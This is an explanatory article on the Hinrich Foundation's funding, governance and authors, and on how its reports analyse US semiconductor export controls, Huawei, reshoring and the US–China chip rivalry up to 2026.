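# The Hinrich Foundation's research on semiconductor export controls and US–China technology rivalry

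## What is the Hinrich Foundation, and who funds and writes its research?

The Hinrich Foundation is a philanthropy based in Singapore that pays for research and education on international trade. Merle A. Hinrich, a publisher who spent his career putting Asian manufacturers in touch with foreign buyers, founded it in 2012 and still chairs it. Its authors cover trade policy, including tariffs, free trade agreements, digital trade and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Since 2020 they have also written about semiconductors, the chips inside computers and phones, and especially about US export controls, the licensing rules that limit which chips and chip-making machines China can buy.

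### The founder and his money

Hinrich studied business and mathematics at the University of Nebraska, took a master's degree in international trade in 1965 and worked for a time in broadcasting, according to Hong Kong Baptist University's *Dr Merle A Hinrich*, the citation for an honorary fellowship. In 1970 he co-founded a publishing company in Hong Kong, and its first magazine, *Asian Sources*, came out in February 1971. The company helped importers abroad find Asian suppliers. It began with Japan, expanded to Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea, and later to China, India and Vietnam, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *About our Founder*. Renamed Global Sources, it listed on NASDAQ in 2000 and started a series of trade fairs for Chinese suppliers in 2003. By 2016 exhibitions were the main business and revenues were $158 million, according to Unquote's *Blackstone-backed Clarion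 acquires Global Sources*.

The clearest public figures on the money come from the sale of that company to funds affiliated with Blackstone, the American private equity firm, which was completed in August 2017. In a filing that May to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2017), Hinrich reported sole or shared control of 64.87% of the shares, most of them his own. That total included the foundation's 1,312,253 shares, or 5.41% of the company, which it held through an investment company. A later filing, the SEC's *Schedule 13D/A* (2017), gives the final price as $20 a share. At that price, the foundation's holding was worth about $26 million, and the shares under Hinrich's sole control about $283 million.

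Neither filing shows how much of the larger sum he later gave away. The foundation calls itself privately endowed and says only that, after the sale, he "channeled his experience" into the foundation. So the $26 million is what it received from one holding in one year, and doesn't indicate the size of the endowment.

According to the May filing, as of 2017 the foundation was a legal entity that Hinrich had set up under the law of Jersey, in the Channel Islands, and a council he chaired made its decisions. *About our Founder* mentions only the base in Singapore. Kathryn Dioth, the chief executive, runs the programmes, the endowment and the operations. She came from banking and asset management and joined Hinrich in 2011 to set up the foundation, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Kathryn Dioth*. The Hinrich Foundation's *Our leaders* also lists Michael Akman, chief executive of the Hinrich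 Family Office, which closely links the foundation's management to the family's money. A four-member advisory board guides and reviews the research. Its members are Kurt Tong of the consultancy The Asia Group, the trade lawyer Henry Gao of Singapore Management University, Andrew Staples of GeoPol Asia, and Andrew Sheng, who specialises in Asian financial systems.

In its descriptions of itself, the foundation does not state the size of its endowment, how the endowment is invested, its yearly spending, the split between research and education, or what it pays authors. The latest annual report linked from those descriptions covers 2024. American private foundations must disclose their assets and grants in a public tax return every year, but a foundation organised in Jersey and run from Singapore files no such return unless it has taxable business in the United States.

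The foundation's money goes into two programmes, education and research. The education programme pays for scholarships and publishes guides to master's degrees in trade, and its alumni association has more than 300 graduates in 50 cities. *Hinrich Foundation* (2025), an entry in fundsforNGOs' directory for grant seekers, reports that the foundation pays up to $25,000 towards a student's tuition and a corporate sponsor matches it. The research programme commissions reports and articles, and publishes an annual index of sustainable trade with the Swiss business school IMD. It also takes outside proposals, which it may fund in full or in part, according to the same entry. A report may therefore have other funders, so readers have to check each one.

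### Neutral platform, declared mission

The foundation's claim to be neutral is in tension with its mission statement. *About our Founder* calls the foundation a neutral platform, designed "not as an advocacy body or an institutional voice". The mission statement commits the foundation to "Opposing protectionism and the weaponization of trade", which means taking a side.

The foundation's opposition to the "weaponization" of trade is hardly noticeable on tariffs, because most economists already share its view. Export controls on chips are more contested. Critics of a US rule that keeps an AI chip out of a Chinese data centre say it turns trade into a weapon, while defenders consider it a security measure, no more protectionist than refusing to sell missiles. The mission statement does not define "weaponization", and unless the word has some narrow meaning, anyone who starts out opposed to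 it has already partly decided whether such a rule is justified.

The foundation says that its research is independent and that authors are responsible for the statements in its publications. If so, the foundation can have its own view of trade and still let the people it publishes reach theirs. Many think tanks work this way. But this is a weaker claim than "neutral platform" suggests, since a funder can skew a body of research without editing any of it, by choosing the topics, fellows and proposals.

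Some evidence suggests that the Hinrich Foundation does not choose only contributors who share its views. In July 2024, the contributors listed in its *Trade and technology* included Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with a hawkish line on China. They also included Nicholas Lardy of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and Christine McDaniel of the Mercatus Center, both of which lean towards open trade. A foundation that wanted a single answer on China would be unlikely to invite de la Bruyère and Picarsic. But the list does not show how often each contributor writes or on what subjects, so the arguments in the chip reports are a better test.

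The fortune behind the foundation came from linking Asian exporters to the world's buyers, which probably does not create much of a conflict of interest. Hinrich and the foundation had no shares in Global Sources after August 2017, well before the chip research began, and its business of magazines and trade fairs never depended much on advanced processors. A present endowment heavily invested in chip makers would be a real conflict, and an outsider cannot rule that out without knowing the holdings.

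Hinrich's career has had a considerable influence on the foundation's outlook. The 1971 statement of purpose for *Asian Sources* tied trade to "world peace through freedom from want", and the foundation says the same mission motivates him today. He built his business on the belief that both sides gain when factories in one country supply buyers in another, whereas export controls on China rest on the worry that some sales make the seller's country less safe. His affiliations have been varied, though. Hong Kong Baptist University records that he sat on the boards of both the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai and the Economic Strategy Institute in Washington, a think tank known for its attacks on Japanese trade practices.

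### Who writes the reports

Most of the foundation's authors work somewhere else. Of the 52 people on the technology list in July 2024, seven held a current Hinrich title. Five were research fellows, a post that people combine with other jobs. Alan Dupont, for example, runs the consultancy Cognoscenti Group, and Kati Suominen runs another, Nextrade Group. The other two, Deborah Elms and the analyst Jia Hui Tee, had staff titles.

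The other contributors come from universities, think tanks and advisory firms. Four came from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. William Reinsch, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, ran the US government's export control office in the 1990s. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy, and two more contributors worked for the Australian advisory firm Dragoman. Someone who sells advice on geopolitical risk has a reason to find the risk large. This doesn't prove that any particular report is wrong, but it is a more immediate interest than any that remains from Hinrich's trade fairs.

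Four authors need an introduction, because the chip research leans on them.

Alex Capri is a research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation and teaches at the National University of Singapore. He led the accounting firm KPMG's trade and customs practice in Asia Pacific from 2007 to 2012, according to the foundation's *Alex Capri*, and earlier worked for the US Treasury and the US Customs Service. *Techno-Nationalism*, a podcast episode from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, adds that he advises company boards, is a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and sits on the board of Purdue University's Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy. Both institutes take a hard view of Chinese technology, which makes them unexpected affiliations for a free-trade campaigner. Capri still held the Hinrich post in February 2025, when he discussed his book *Techno-Nationalism* in *Alex Capri Interview*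 (Capri, 2025). The title is his term for mercantilist policy that ties a nation's technology to its security, prosperity and social stability. The book draws largely on research that the foundation commissioned, according to its launch notice, the Hinrich Foundation's *Techno-Nationalism* (2024), so it does not independently confirm the foundation's reports.

Stephen Olson, a former US trade negotiator, wrote about the WTO and trade negotiations as a senior research fellow at the foundation. By July 2024 the foundation listed him as a former fellow.

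Keith Rockwell was a senior research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation in November 2025, according to its profile of him, *Keith M. Rockwell*. He was the WTO's spokesperson for more than 25 years and a director there until he retired in June 2022.

As of May 2026, Deborah Elms is the foundation's head of trade policy. She previously founded and ran the Asian Trade Centre, which worked with governments and companies on trade negotiations. *Deborah Elms Bio* (2024), from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, also lists her as a board member of a United Nations project that helps countries prepare for trade and investment talks.

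### How chips get made, and what an export control does

These authors write about semiconductors, which no country makes alone. A leading-edge chip, made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, can hold tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny switches, on a piece of silicon. Production has three steps.

The first step is design, in which engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. American firms lead in both chip design (Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm) and the software. Most big designers own no factories, so they send the finished design to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds up the circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of operations that take months. Taiwan dominates the most advanced fabrication through one company, TSMC. South Korea comes next with Samsung, and South Korea also leads in memory chips. Legacy chips, which are made with older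 processes, come from many more places, and China makes a large and growing share of them. The last step is assembly, in which a plant cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and seals each one in a package that connects it to the rest of the device. Taiwan and China do most of this work, and Malaysia is another large centre.

The fabs in turn depend on machines from elsewhere. ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the rest. Economists call a production sequence spread over several countries a global value chain. It is efficient, and it allows several governments to cut off supply.

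AI makes those points more valuable. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once. Smaller transistors let a chip do more of them with the same electricity, and fast memory beside the processor keeps it supplied with data. A developer with older chips can still train a model, but needs more chips, power and time, and loses part of the benefit of the extra chips because they spend longer passing data to each other. Cutting a country off from the best chips should therefore slow its AI work or raise the cost. The size of this effect is disputed, and much of the argument about export controls depends on it.

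An export control is a rule that may require a company to get a government licence before it sends a product or technology to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If any of these facts triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse it. The requirement works as a ban if BIS refuses nearly all applications, but amounts to paperwork if it approves nearly all of them. BIS also keeps the Entity List, and firms need a licence to send controlled items to any organisation on it.

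Most chip fabrication happens outside the United States, so the US rules get much of their force from two provisions that apply abroad. Under the de minimis rule, US controls cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25%. A $1 million machine built in Japan would exceed that threshold with $300,000 of controlled American parts, and its maker could get below the threshold by buying some of those parts elsewhere.

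The foreign direct product rule is harder to escape because it extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, regardless of what the goods contain. BIS used it in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan relied on American equipment, so TSMC needed a US licence to keep making Huawei-designed chips, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders.

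## How do its semiconductor reports explain the US–China rivalry?

Between January 2020 and August 2022, Alex Capri wrote four reports and an article on chips for the foundation. He explains the rivalry as a series of actions and responses. China subsidised its technology companies and pressed foreign ones to hand over know-how. The United States responded with export controls. China then tried harder to do without American suppliers, and by 2022 the United States was subsidising chip factories too.

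### Techno-nationalism and its four themes

Capri (2020), in *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War*, describes techno-nationalism as a new form of mercantilism, the old European doctrine that a state should manage trade to increase its own wealth and power. In his account, techno-nationalist governments treat technology as a matter of national security and intervene partly to protect their markets from foreigners they consider hostile or opportunistic. They also promote national champions, hoping to turn a commercial lead into geopolitical leverage.

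*Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* (Capri, 2021) lists four themes that run through the series. The first is strategic decoupling, the separation of American and Chinese supply chains in sensitive industries. Capri groups it with reshoring, which moves production back home, and ring-fencing, which isolates an operation so that its technology can't leak. The second is technology alliances, which bring other governments into the rivalry. After American pressure, for example, the Dutch authorities delayed ASML's licence to sell SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, an extreme ultraviolet machine worth about $150 million. The third is innovation mercantilism, or heavy state spending on research and factories. The fourth is the position of foreign companies that produce in China for Chinese customers, a strategy known as in-China-for-China.

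The definition is broad enough to cover a Chinese state loan, an American licence rule and a European subsidy. That helps Capri show that governments with very different politics have started to behave alike, but it doesn't explain why one chooses a subsidy and another a control. He also treats Washington's adoption of such policies as proof that China's are working, but their adoption shows only that American officials were worried about Huawei. Capri's own evidence is that decades of Chinese industrial policy had left the country dependent on foreigners for chips. He correctly predicted in January 2020 that the new approach would outlast that year's presidential election, and the Biden administration kept the Trump controls and added to them.

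Most of the figures in the series come from trade bodies, market-research firms and newspapers. For the first report, Capri also interviewed managers at chip companies and sent questionnaires, but he does not say how many of either. His account of cause and effect relies on two case studies, Huawei and TSMC. Both companies were at the centre of the dispute and may not be typical of the industry.

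According to a notice in the 2021 report, the foundation accepts no external funding and operates a charity in the United States and a company in Singapore. American charities of that type normally file public tax returns, so some of the foundation's finances may be open to inspection.

### How much China bought abroad

According to Capri, China imported about $300 billion of chips in 2018, more than it spent on foreign oil. This figure overstates China's own chip use. By his count, the country also made 90% of the world's smartphones and 65% of its personal computers, so many of the imported chips were exported again in finished goods.

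A better measure is the share of Chinese demand that local factories could meet. The report's figures for this are inconsistent, though all of them show a large dependence. Capri puts domestic production at 9% of consumption in one paragraph and 16% shortly afterwards, with Chinese companies making half of the 16%. He also says that factories in China made $23.8 billion of chips in 2018, of which Chinese-owned companies made $4.7 billion. Those amounts are about 15% and 3% of the $154 billion he gives for the Chinese market.

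The dependence also extended beyond purchases of finished chips. HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, had designed a phone chip that Capri considered on a par with Apple's. But HiSilicon licensed the underlying designs from Arm in Britain and relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make the chip, and TSMC bought machines from American suppliers.

American companies depended on China as well. Qualcomm earned about 65% of its revenue there, Micron 51% and Intel 24%, according to Capri's *Strategic US-China decoupling in the tech sector* (2020). Some of that revenue also came from chips that went into exported phones and computers. Even so, controls that hurt Huawei were bound to hurt its American suppliers, because $11 billion of the roughly $70 billion Huawei spent on components in 2018 went to American technology.

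### How a control follows a part

BIS, the US export control agency, gives each controlled item a five-character code. Capri traces these codes along the semiconductor supply chain. One covers design technology, and others cover the light-sensitive chemicals spread on wafers, the production machines, the test equipment and the software. Each time an item changes hands, the seller has to check again whether it needs a licence. A chip may cross borders dozens of times before it reaches a product, so the checks and record-keeping are expensive, and a company that makes a mistake can lose its export privileges.

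Capri illustrates the de minimis rule with a British-made hydrophone array, a line of underwater microphones that a ship tows behind it. The array sells for $950 and contains a controlled American chip worth $250, so the American share of its price is 26.3%. That is above the 25% threshold, so the maker needs a US licence to ship the array to Russia. If the chip's price fell to $200 and the array's price rose to $1,000, the share would drop to 20% and the maker would not need a licence.

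Even a smaller change would have been enough. If the array sold for $1,000 and the chip still cost $250, the share would be exactly 25%, which does not exceed the threshold. The device and its military value are the same in every version, but the rule is based only on price. Capri adds that the US government can tighten the rule just as easily by lowering the threshold. At 10%, the $1,000 array could contain no more than $100 of controlled American parts.

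The example makes avoidance look a little too easy. The calculation uses fair market values, so a company can't just make up a price for the invoice. It has to find a cheaper part, buy the part from another country or add real value abroad. The example also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which the United States imposed far stricter controls on Russia.

The other route around the controls that Capri describes is the second incorporation rule. If a manufacturer outside the United States puts a controlled American processor into a circuit board, and another manufacturer puts that board into a laptop, the processor counts towards the American content of the board but not of the laptop. The laptop is therefore free of the licence requirement. The board must be a stand-alone, mass-market product, so a board made specially for one customer does not qualify. In 2020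 the rule existed only in BIS guidance, not in the regulations. Capri thought BIS might withdraw it because Huawei had told its suppliers to use it.

Both rules give a manufacturer a reason to buy fewer American parts. A manufacturer that removes these parts keeps its Chinese customers, saves the cost of tracing the parts and no longer has to worry about the next change in US policy. Capri calls this the "de-Americanization" of value chains. He points to American satellite makers, which moved key parts of their supply chains abroad when controls tightened in the 1980s and 1990s. As restrictions affected about $12 billion of American chip sales, Samsung sold more chips to Huawei and other Chinese companies.

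How far a company can act on this incentive depends on what alternatives it has. Capri repeats Huawei's claim that it had replaced all the American technology in its P30 phone, and he lists Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, which make chip-design software, among the replaced suppliers. Five months later, Capri reported that these three companies held 90% of their market and that TSMC could not easily do without them. A phone maker can switch radio-chip suppliers fairly quickly, but replacing the design software is much harder.

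### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

The June 2020 report starts with Huawei's rise. The company's revenue grew from about $20 billion in 2009 to $122 billion in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* calculated that it had received about $75 billion in state support, 17 times as much as its Finnish rival Nokia. Capri expected subsidies like these to drive Western policy more than the security allegations against Huawei, for which he saw no conclusive public evidence. But $46 billion of the $75 billion was in loans and credit lines. Huawei has to repay loans, so the subsidy is only the interest it saves, which is much less than the amount it borrows. Capri does report the objection that Cisco, an American competitor, had received about $44 billion in defence contracts, grants and tax breaks.

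Capri then discusses the foreign direct product rule, which BIS rewrote in May 2020 and extended that August. After that, Huawei's suppliers could no longer avoid US controls by keeping American content below the de minimis threshold. American companies supplied more than half of the world's chip-making machines, so the rule reached almost every advanced factory. He writes that the change cut off any company on the Entity List, but the 2020 version applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates.

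Huawei used the months before the deadline to stockpile, and pressed TSMC for two million extra 7-nanometre chips for its 5G base stations. (The nanometre figure labels the generation of the manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) By September 2020 production of its best phone chips had stopped. This is the strongest case study in the series because the cause, date and effect are all clear. Capri had already warned in January 2020 that Huawei was vulnerable because TSMC relied on American machines, although he expected Washington to pressure Taiwan's government rather than rewrite its own rule.

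The new rule also made "de-Americanization" far harder, because a supplier now had to replace the American machines in its factory as well as American parts. That requirement gave China a reason to build a whole industry of its own. Capri predicted that China would commit fully to building one, and that American companies would not win back the customers they lost. The damage to Huawei was severe but not permanent. In August 2023, the company released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC.

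### China's attempt to catch up

In 2020, the year of the rule change, China's imports of chip technology rose to nearly $380 billion, partly because companies were stockpiling. Chinese manufacturers supplied only 6% of domestic sales that year, according to Capri's *China's microchip ambitions* (2021). The government was aiming for 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, but Capri thought reaching that level might take decades.

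Capri's reason is the number of separate skills that a chip factory needs. Wafer production uses more than 50 types of specialised equipment and over 150 specialised materials, and a few companies have spent decades refining each of them by trial and error, gaining experience that money alone does not buy. Beijing responded by picking a Chinese "mirror" for each important foreign supplier. Naura, for example, was to replace the American equipment maker Applied Materials. Capri judged the American task easier, since nearly all the companies Washington needed were American or came from friendly countries.

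Memory chips were the exception. The state-backed Yangtze Memory was mass-producing advanced flash memory and could undercut its rivals because it kept expanding while losing money. Capri forecast a glut, and memory prices did collapse in 2022 and 2023, but mainly because demand for phones and computers was weak. By late 2025, demand from AI data centres had made memory scarce.

Foreign companies in China faced what Capri calls a Faustian bargain, in which a government that intended to replace them gave them access to the world's largest chip market. He advised them to make older chips in China, keep their best technology elsewhere and bring in a newer generation whenever local competitors caught up. TSMC did roughly this when it invested $2.87 billion in Nanjing to make chips with a 28-nanometre process that was two or three generations old, while planning much more advanced factories for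 Arizona.

The in-China-for-China strategy works only if Washington does not restrict older chips. By August 2022 the US government had moved its licensing threshold from 10 to 14 nanometres and was considering 28, according to Capri's article *CHIPS on the table* (Hinrich Foundation, 2022). He warned that this would upend the in-China-for-China business of TSMC, Samsung and the American companies. Much broader controls followed in October 2022.

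Capri compares the contest to a horse race, in which a government can help its own horse run faster or trip up the other. The chip executives he interviewed wanted money for research and education and disliked export controls. They argued that losing Chinese sales would leave less money for research, which is plausible. But companies that earn a quarter to two-thirds of their revenue in China would oppose the controls whether or not the controls made the United States safer, so the executives' agreement is weak evidence either way.

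### Bringing factories back to America

The US share of world chip-making capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, according to Capri. He calls this a "free-fall", though the share could have fallen even while American capacity grew, if Asian capacity grew faster. Cost accounts for part of the shift. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated that building and running a fab costs at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. The association was lobbying for subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to stress the gap.

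The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $280 billion to make the United States more competitive, including about $52 billion for chip subsidies, tax credits and research. Capri had already estimated that $50 billion over five years would raise the American share from 12% to about 15%, recovering 3 of the 25 percentage points lost since 1990. He expected larger gains to take sustained funding over a much longer period. He also cites the precedent of SEMATECH, a research consortium that the US government and 14 chip makers formed in 1987. He credits it with much of the industry's recovery from Japanese competition, but doesn't try to separate its effect from other causes, such as Japan's economic troubles in the 1990s.

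The case for spending the money anyway depends on Taiwan. Capri writes that Taiwanese companies account for more than 60% of global chip manufacturing, but the chart behind this claim covers only revenue from contract manufacturing, in which a factory makes chips that other companies have designed. Taiwan had 63% of that revenue in 2020. The figure excludes companies that make their own designs, such as Intel and most memory producers. Another chart in the same report gives TSMC 15% of the world's capacity on 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in commercial use, behind Samsung with 21%. Taiwan's position in the most advanced chips was much stronger, and it supports Capri's argument better than the 60% figure does.

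Capri writes that Taiwan's chip production could stop because of a conflict with China, an epidemic, a power cut, or a drought, since fabs use a great deal of water. He also rejects the idea of a "silicon shield", that nobody will risk a war over an island whose chips everyone needs. He calls it a myth because political forces could override the economic interest. The chance that the shield might fail is enough to justify having factories elsewhere, but it may still have some deterrent effect. If it does, moving production out of Taiwan weakens it, and Capri does not weigh this drawback.

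In the 2022 article, the most sceptical of the five pieces, Capri argues that supply chains organise themselves around efficiency when governments leave them alone, so factories that governments move for political reasons will face higher costs, labour shortages and mismatches between supply and demand. He writes that reshoring might fail or at best produce the "Galapagos syndrome", in which products evolve in an isolated market and can't compete outside it. His example in the first report is the Japanese company NEC, which dominated its home mobile phone market with phones built to local standards and had to leave the business in 2013.

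The cost argument is well supported, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, made a similar one about the shortage of skilled American labour. The comparison with NEC is weaker because NEC's phones followed Japanese standards, whereas a TSMC plant in Arizona makes the same designs for the same customers as a plant in Taiwan. Isolation is a greater danger for Chinese manufacturers, which have to work around the foreign tools they can't buy.

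### The reshoring forecasts and what followed

In June 2020 Capri predicted that TSMC's planned $12 billion plant in Arizona would set off a wave of reshoring. A year later he reported that the site might grow to six fabs, and listed opening dates of 2024 for the first of them and 2023 for a Samsung plant in Texas. TSMC met its date, starting volume production of 4-nanometre chips at the end of 2024. By March 2025 its plans for Arizona had grown to six fabs and $165 billion in spending. Samsung moved its project from Austin to nearby Taylor and missed its date by years. Intel opened the first of its two new Arizona fabs in 2025.

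The factories came without the Galapagos outcome, since Apple, Nvidia and AMD all use TSMC's Arizona plant for chips they sell around the world. Taiwan still kept its lead. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips there in late 2025, when Arizona was still producing 4-nanometre ones. It expects only about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips to be in Arizona once the site is complete. The market-research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC alone earned about 70% of contract-manufacturing revenue in 2025, a larger share than all Taiwanese companies together had in 2020.

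Capri's estimate of a 15% American share is still a forecast. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected a similar share in 2024, 14% in 2032, but its projection assumed far more private investment than companies had announced when Capri wrote. His caution about how much $50 billion would buy looks better founded than his fear that the products would suit only an isolated market.

### The book

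The June 2021 reports announced Capri's book, *Techno-Nationalism: How it's reshaping trade, geopolitics, and society*, for that year. Judging by its subtitle, the book covers more than chips. The foundation announced its launch in 2024. By then Washington had passed the CHIPS Act and greatly expanded its export controls, so Capri could check his early forecasts against events.

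## What do its authors say about AI chip controls and trade rules?

In October 2022, two months after Capri's last chip article for the foundation, BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole of China. Its earlier controls had mostly singled out companies such as Huawei. The Hinrich Foundation's *The chip wars take a dramatic turn* (2022), a reading list, called the new rule a "watershed". It recommended an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on how the rule could cut off China's access to advanced AI, and another by Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who warned that new chip rules could be very bad for firms in both countries. The foundation's own contributors disagree about how broad the controls should be and whether they target the right part of the industry.

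### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule required licences for advanced AI chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse these licences. The foreign direct product rule extended the limits to goods made abroad. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the computing speed of its best chips, lowered the data speed and went on selling to China. According to CSIS (2025), BIS concluded that these versions gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-speed test and extended the controls to many more chips and machines. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, computed far more slowly but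 had plenty of fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips beside an AI processor, to its export controls. Huawei's AI chips need this memory too, so the update limited what China could make as well as what it could buy. This matched the aims CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* attributes to the whole series of controls: keep advanced AI chips from China, stop it obtaining or building substitutes, and let American companies keep earning money from less advanced products. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Holland & Knight, 2024).

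The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, as Wu recounts in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as a return from a "freeze" to a "sliding scale". Under a freeze, the performance limit stays fixed while American chips improve, so China falls further behind every year. A sliding scale lets China buy chips that remain somewhat behind the best ones, in the hope that it will keep relying on American technology. But in September, Beijing told China's largest technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025).

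President Trump then approved a more powerful chip, the H200, in December 2025. By BIS's measure of processing performance, it is more than six times as powerful as the H20. On 13 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The White House also gave TSMC a licence to ship American chipmaking tools to its Chinese factories, as CEPA's *US Chips and China* notes.

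In Congress, by contrast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act in April 2026, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, especially those from allied countries, as the state newspaper China Daily reported in *True security and competitiveness come from openness and cooperation* (2026). The Chip Security Act, also before Congress that spring, would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

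### Fuller's case for narrow controls

Douglas B. Fuller, then at City University of Hong Kong, argued against broad controls three months before BIS imposed them. The Hinrich Foundation republished his article, *Biden's united front targets China's fight for silicon supremacy* (2022), which had first appeared in *East Asia Forum Quarterly* that June. Fuller praised the Biden administration for restricting only firms that supplied Huawei, the Chinese military or police forces that abused human rights. He thought the administration had arrived at this policy by accident, because its hawks and free traders had blocked each other.

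Fuller argues that a Chinese chip maker that can still buy American machines has little reason to try inferior Chinese ones, so Chinese toolmakers struggle to find buyers. Likewise, foreign suppliers that can still sell to most of China have little reason to remove American parts from their products. Broad controls change both incentives, and he expected them to push Chinese and foreign businesses into building a supply chain without the United States.

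He had some evidence that companies were already considering it. In 2020 the chief executive of KLA, an American equipment maker, suggested that the company might "de-Americanize" its products. American producers estimated that someone could build an advanced factory without American content in four to six years, using Dutch machines from ASML. Japanese suppliers were telling Chinese customers that their equipment carried less regulatory risk.

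Fuller was too pessimistic about the allies, at least at first. He had reported that Japan and South Korea were passively resisting joint controls, but Japan and the Netherlands both restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023. This also made the quickest route to a factory without American content much harder, because it depended on ASML. But cooperation has remained incomplete. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that non-US toolmakers had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington added controls on American toolmakers.

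His forecast of a rival supply chain has held up better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers of older chips are switching to domestic ones, partly to protect themselves from future controls. It also cites TrendForce's projection that Chinese suppliers would have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026.

A market share can rise without any increase in output, though. If Chinese companies sell 30 AI chips and foreign companies sell 70, controls that cut foreign sales to 30 would raise the Chinese share from 30% to 50%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips. Beijing's own instructions not to buy from Nvidia have the same effect. China's capacity for older chips had been growing much faster than world demand since 2014, well before the controls that Fuller feared, so the controls can explain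 only part of the trend.

Stephen Olson made a similar point in the Hinrich Foundation's *Will US semiconductor restrictions on China backfire?* (2023). China had already committed itself to replacing foreign technology, he wrote, so the controls might speed up that effort but did not start it. He declined to call the policy a success or a mistake. He thought the result would depend on whether American companies lost too much revenue to keep innovating, how strongly China retaliated, and how many restricted chips still got through.

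He cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American chip companies would lose 37% of their sales if they could do no business in China. The controls never went that far, and Nvidia, the company most exposed to them, gained far more from demand for AI chips elsewhere than it lost to the controls. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to more than $130 billion in the one ending in January 2025.

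China's response was still fairly muted when Olson wrote in June 2023, but he named rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, as a likely means of retaliation. Three weeks later Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences, and in April 2025 it extended the requirement to several rare earths. Olson also reported early signs that Chinese AI firms were reaching restricted chips through cloud services and intermediaries. He expected some leakage under any controls this broad, and thought perhaps the biggest unknown was whether partner countries would keep cooperating in the long term.

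### Competing for the whole chain

Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, the two hawkish contributors from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argue in the Hinrich Foundation's *Understanding how China secured its chip stack* (2025) that American policy wrongly treats the contest as a race to make the best chip, while China competes for every stage of production. They say China is willing to take over businesses with proven technology and low profits, because low profits drive out competitors and can leave China with a monopoly.

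They point to gallium, germanium, graphite, tungsten and the rare earths, whose production or processing China dominates. American chip companies also use Chinese plants for testing, packaging and final assembly. A less familiar example is Zhongji Innolight, which they call the world's leading supplier of optical modules. These convert electrical signals into light and back, so that chips across an AI data centre can exchange data quickly. An American data centre may therefore depend on a Chinese company to connect its Nvidia processors.

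Some of their other evidence is weaker. They open with a silicon-free transistor built by a team at Peking University, and cite it and the AI company DeepSeek as proof that American controls have not deterred Chinese innovation. But a laboratory transistor may be many years from mass production, and the controls were meant to restrict factories and supplies of AI chips, which university physicists don't need for their work.

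Picarsic and de La Bruyère doubt that subsidies like those in the CHIPS Act can solve the problem. They want Washington to use tariffs and import restrictions to make dependence on China more expensive, so that investors fund American and allied suppliers.

Events in 2025 supported their diagnosis more than their remedy. The United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods that April, and within days Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, which manufacturers could not quickly source elsewhere. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technology détente. A tariff can redirect buyers who have a second supplier, but those without one pay more and China can still cut them off, so the alternative mines and refineries have to come first. Triolo made a related argument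 in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, that Chinese retaliation had turned export controls into a contest in which both sides could use leverage.

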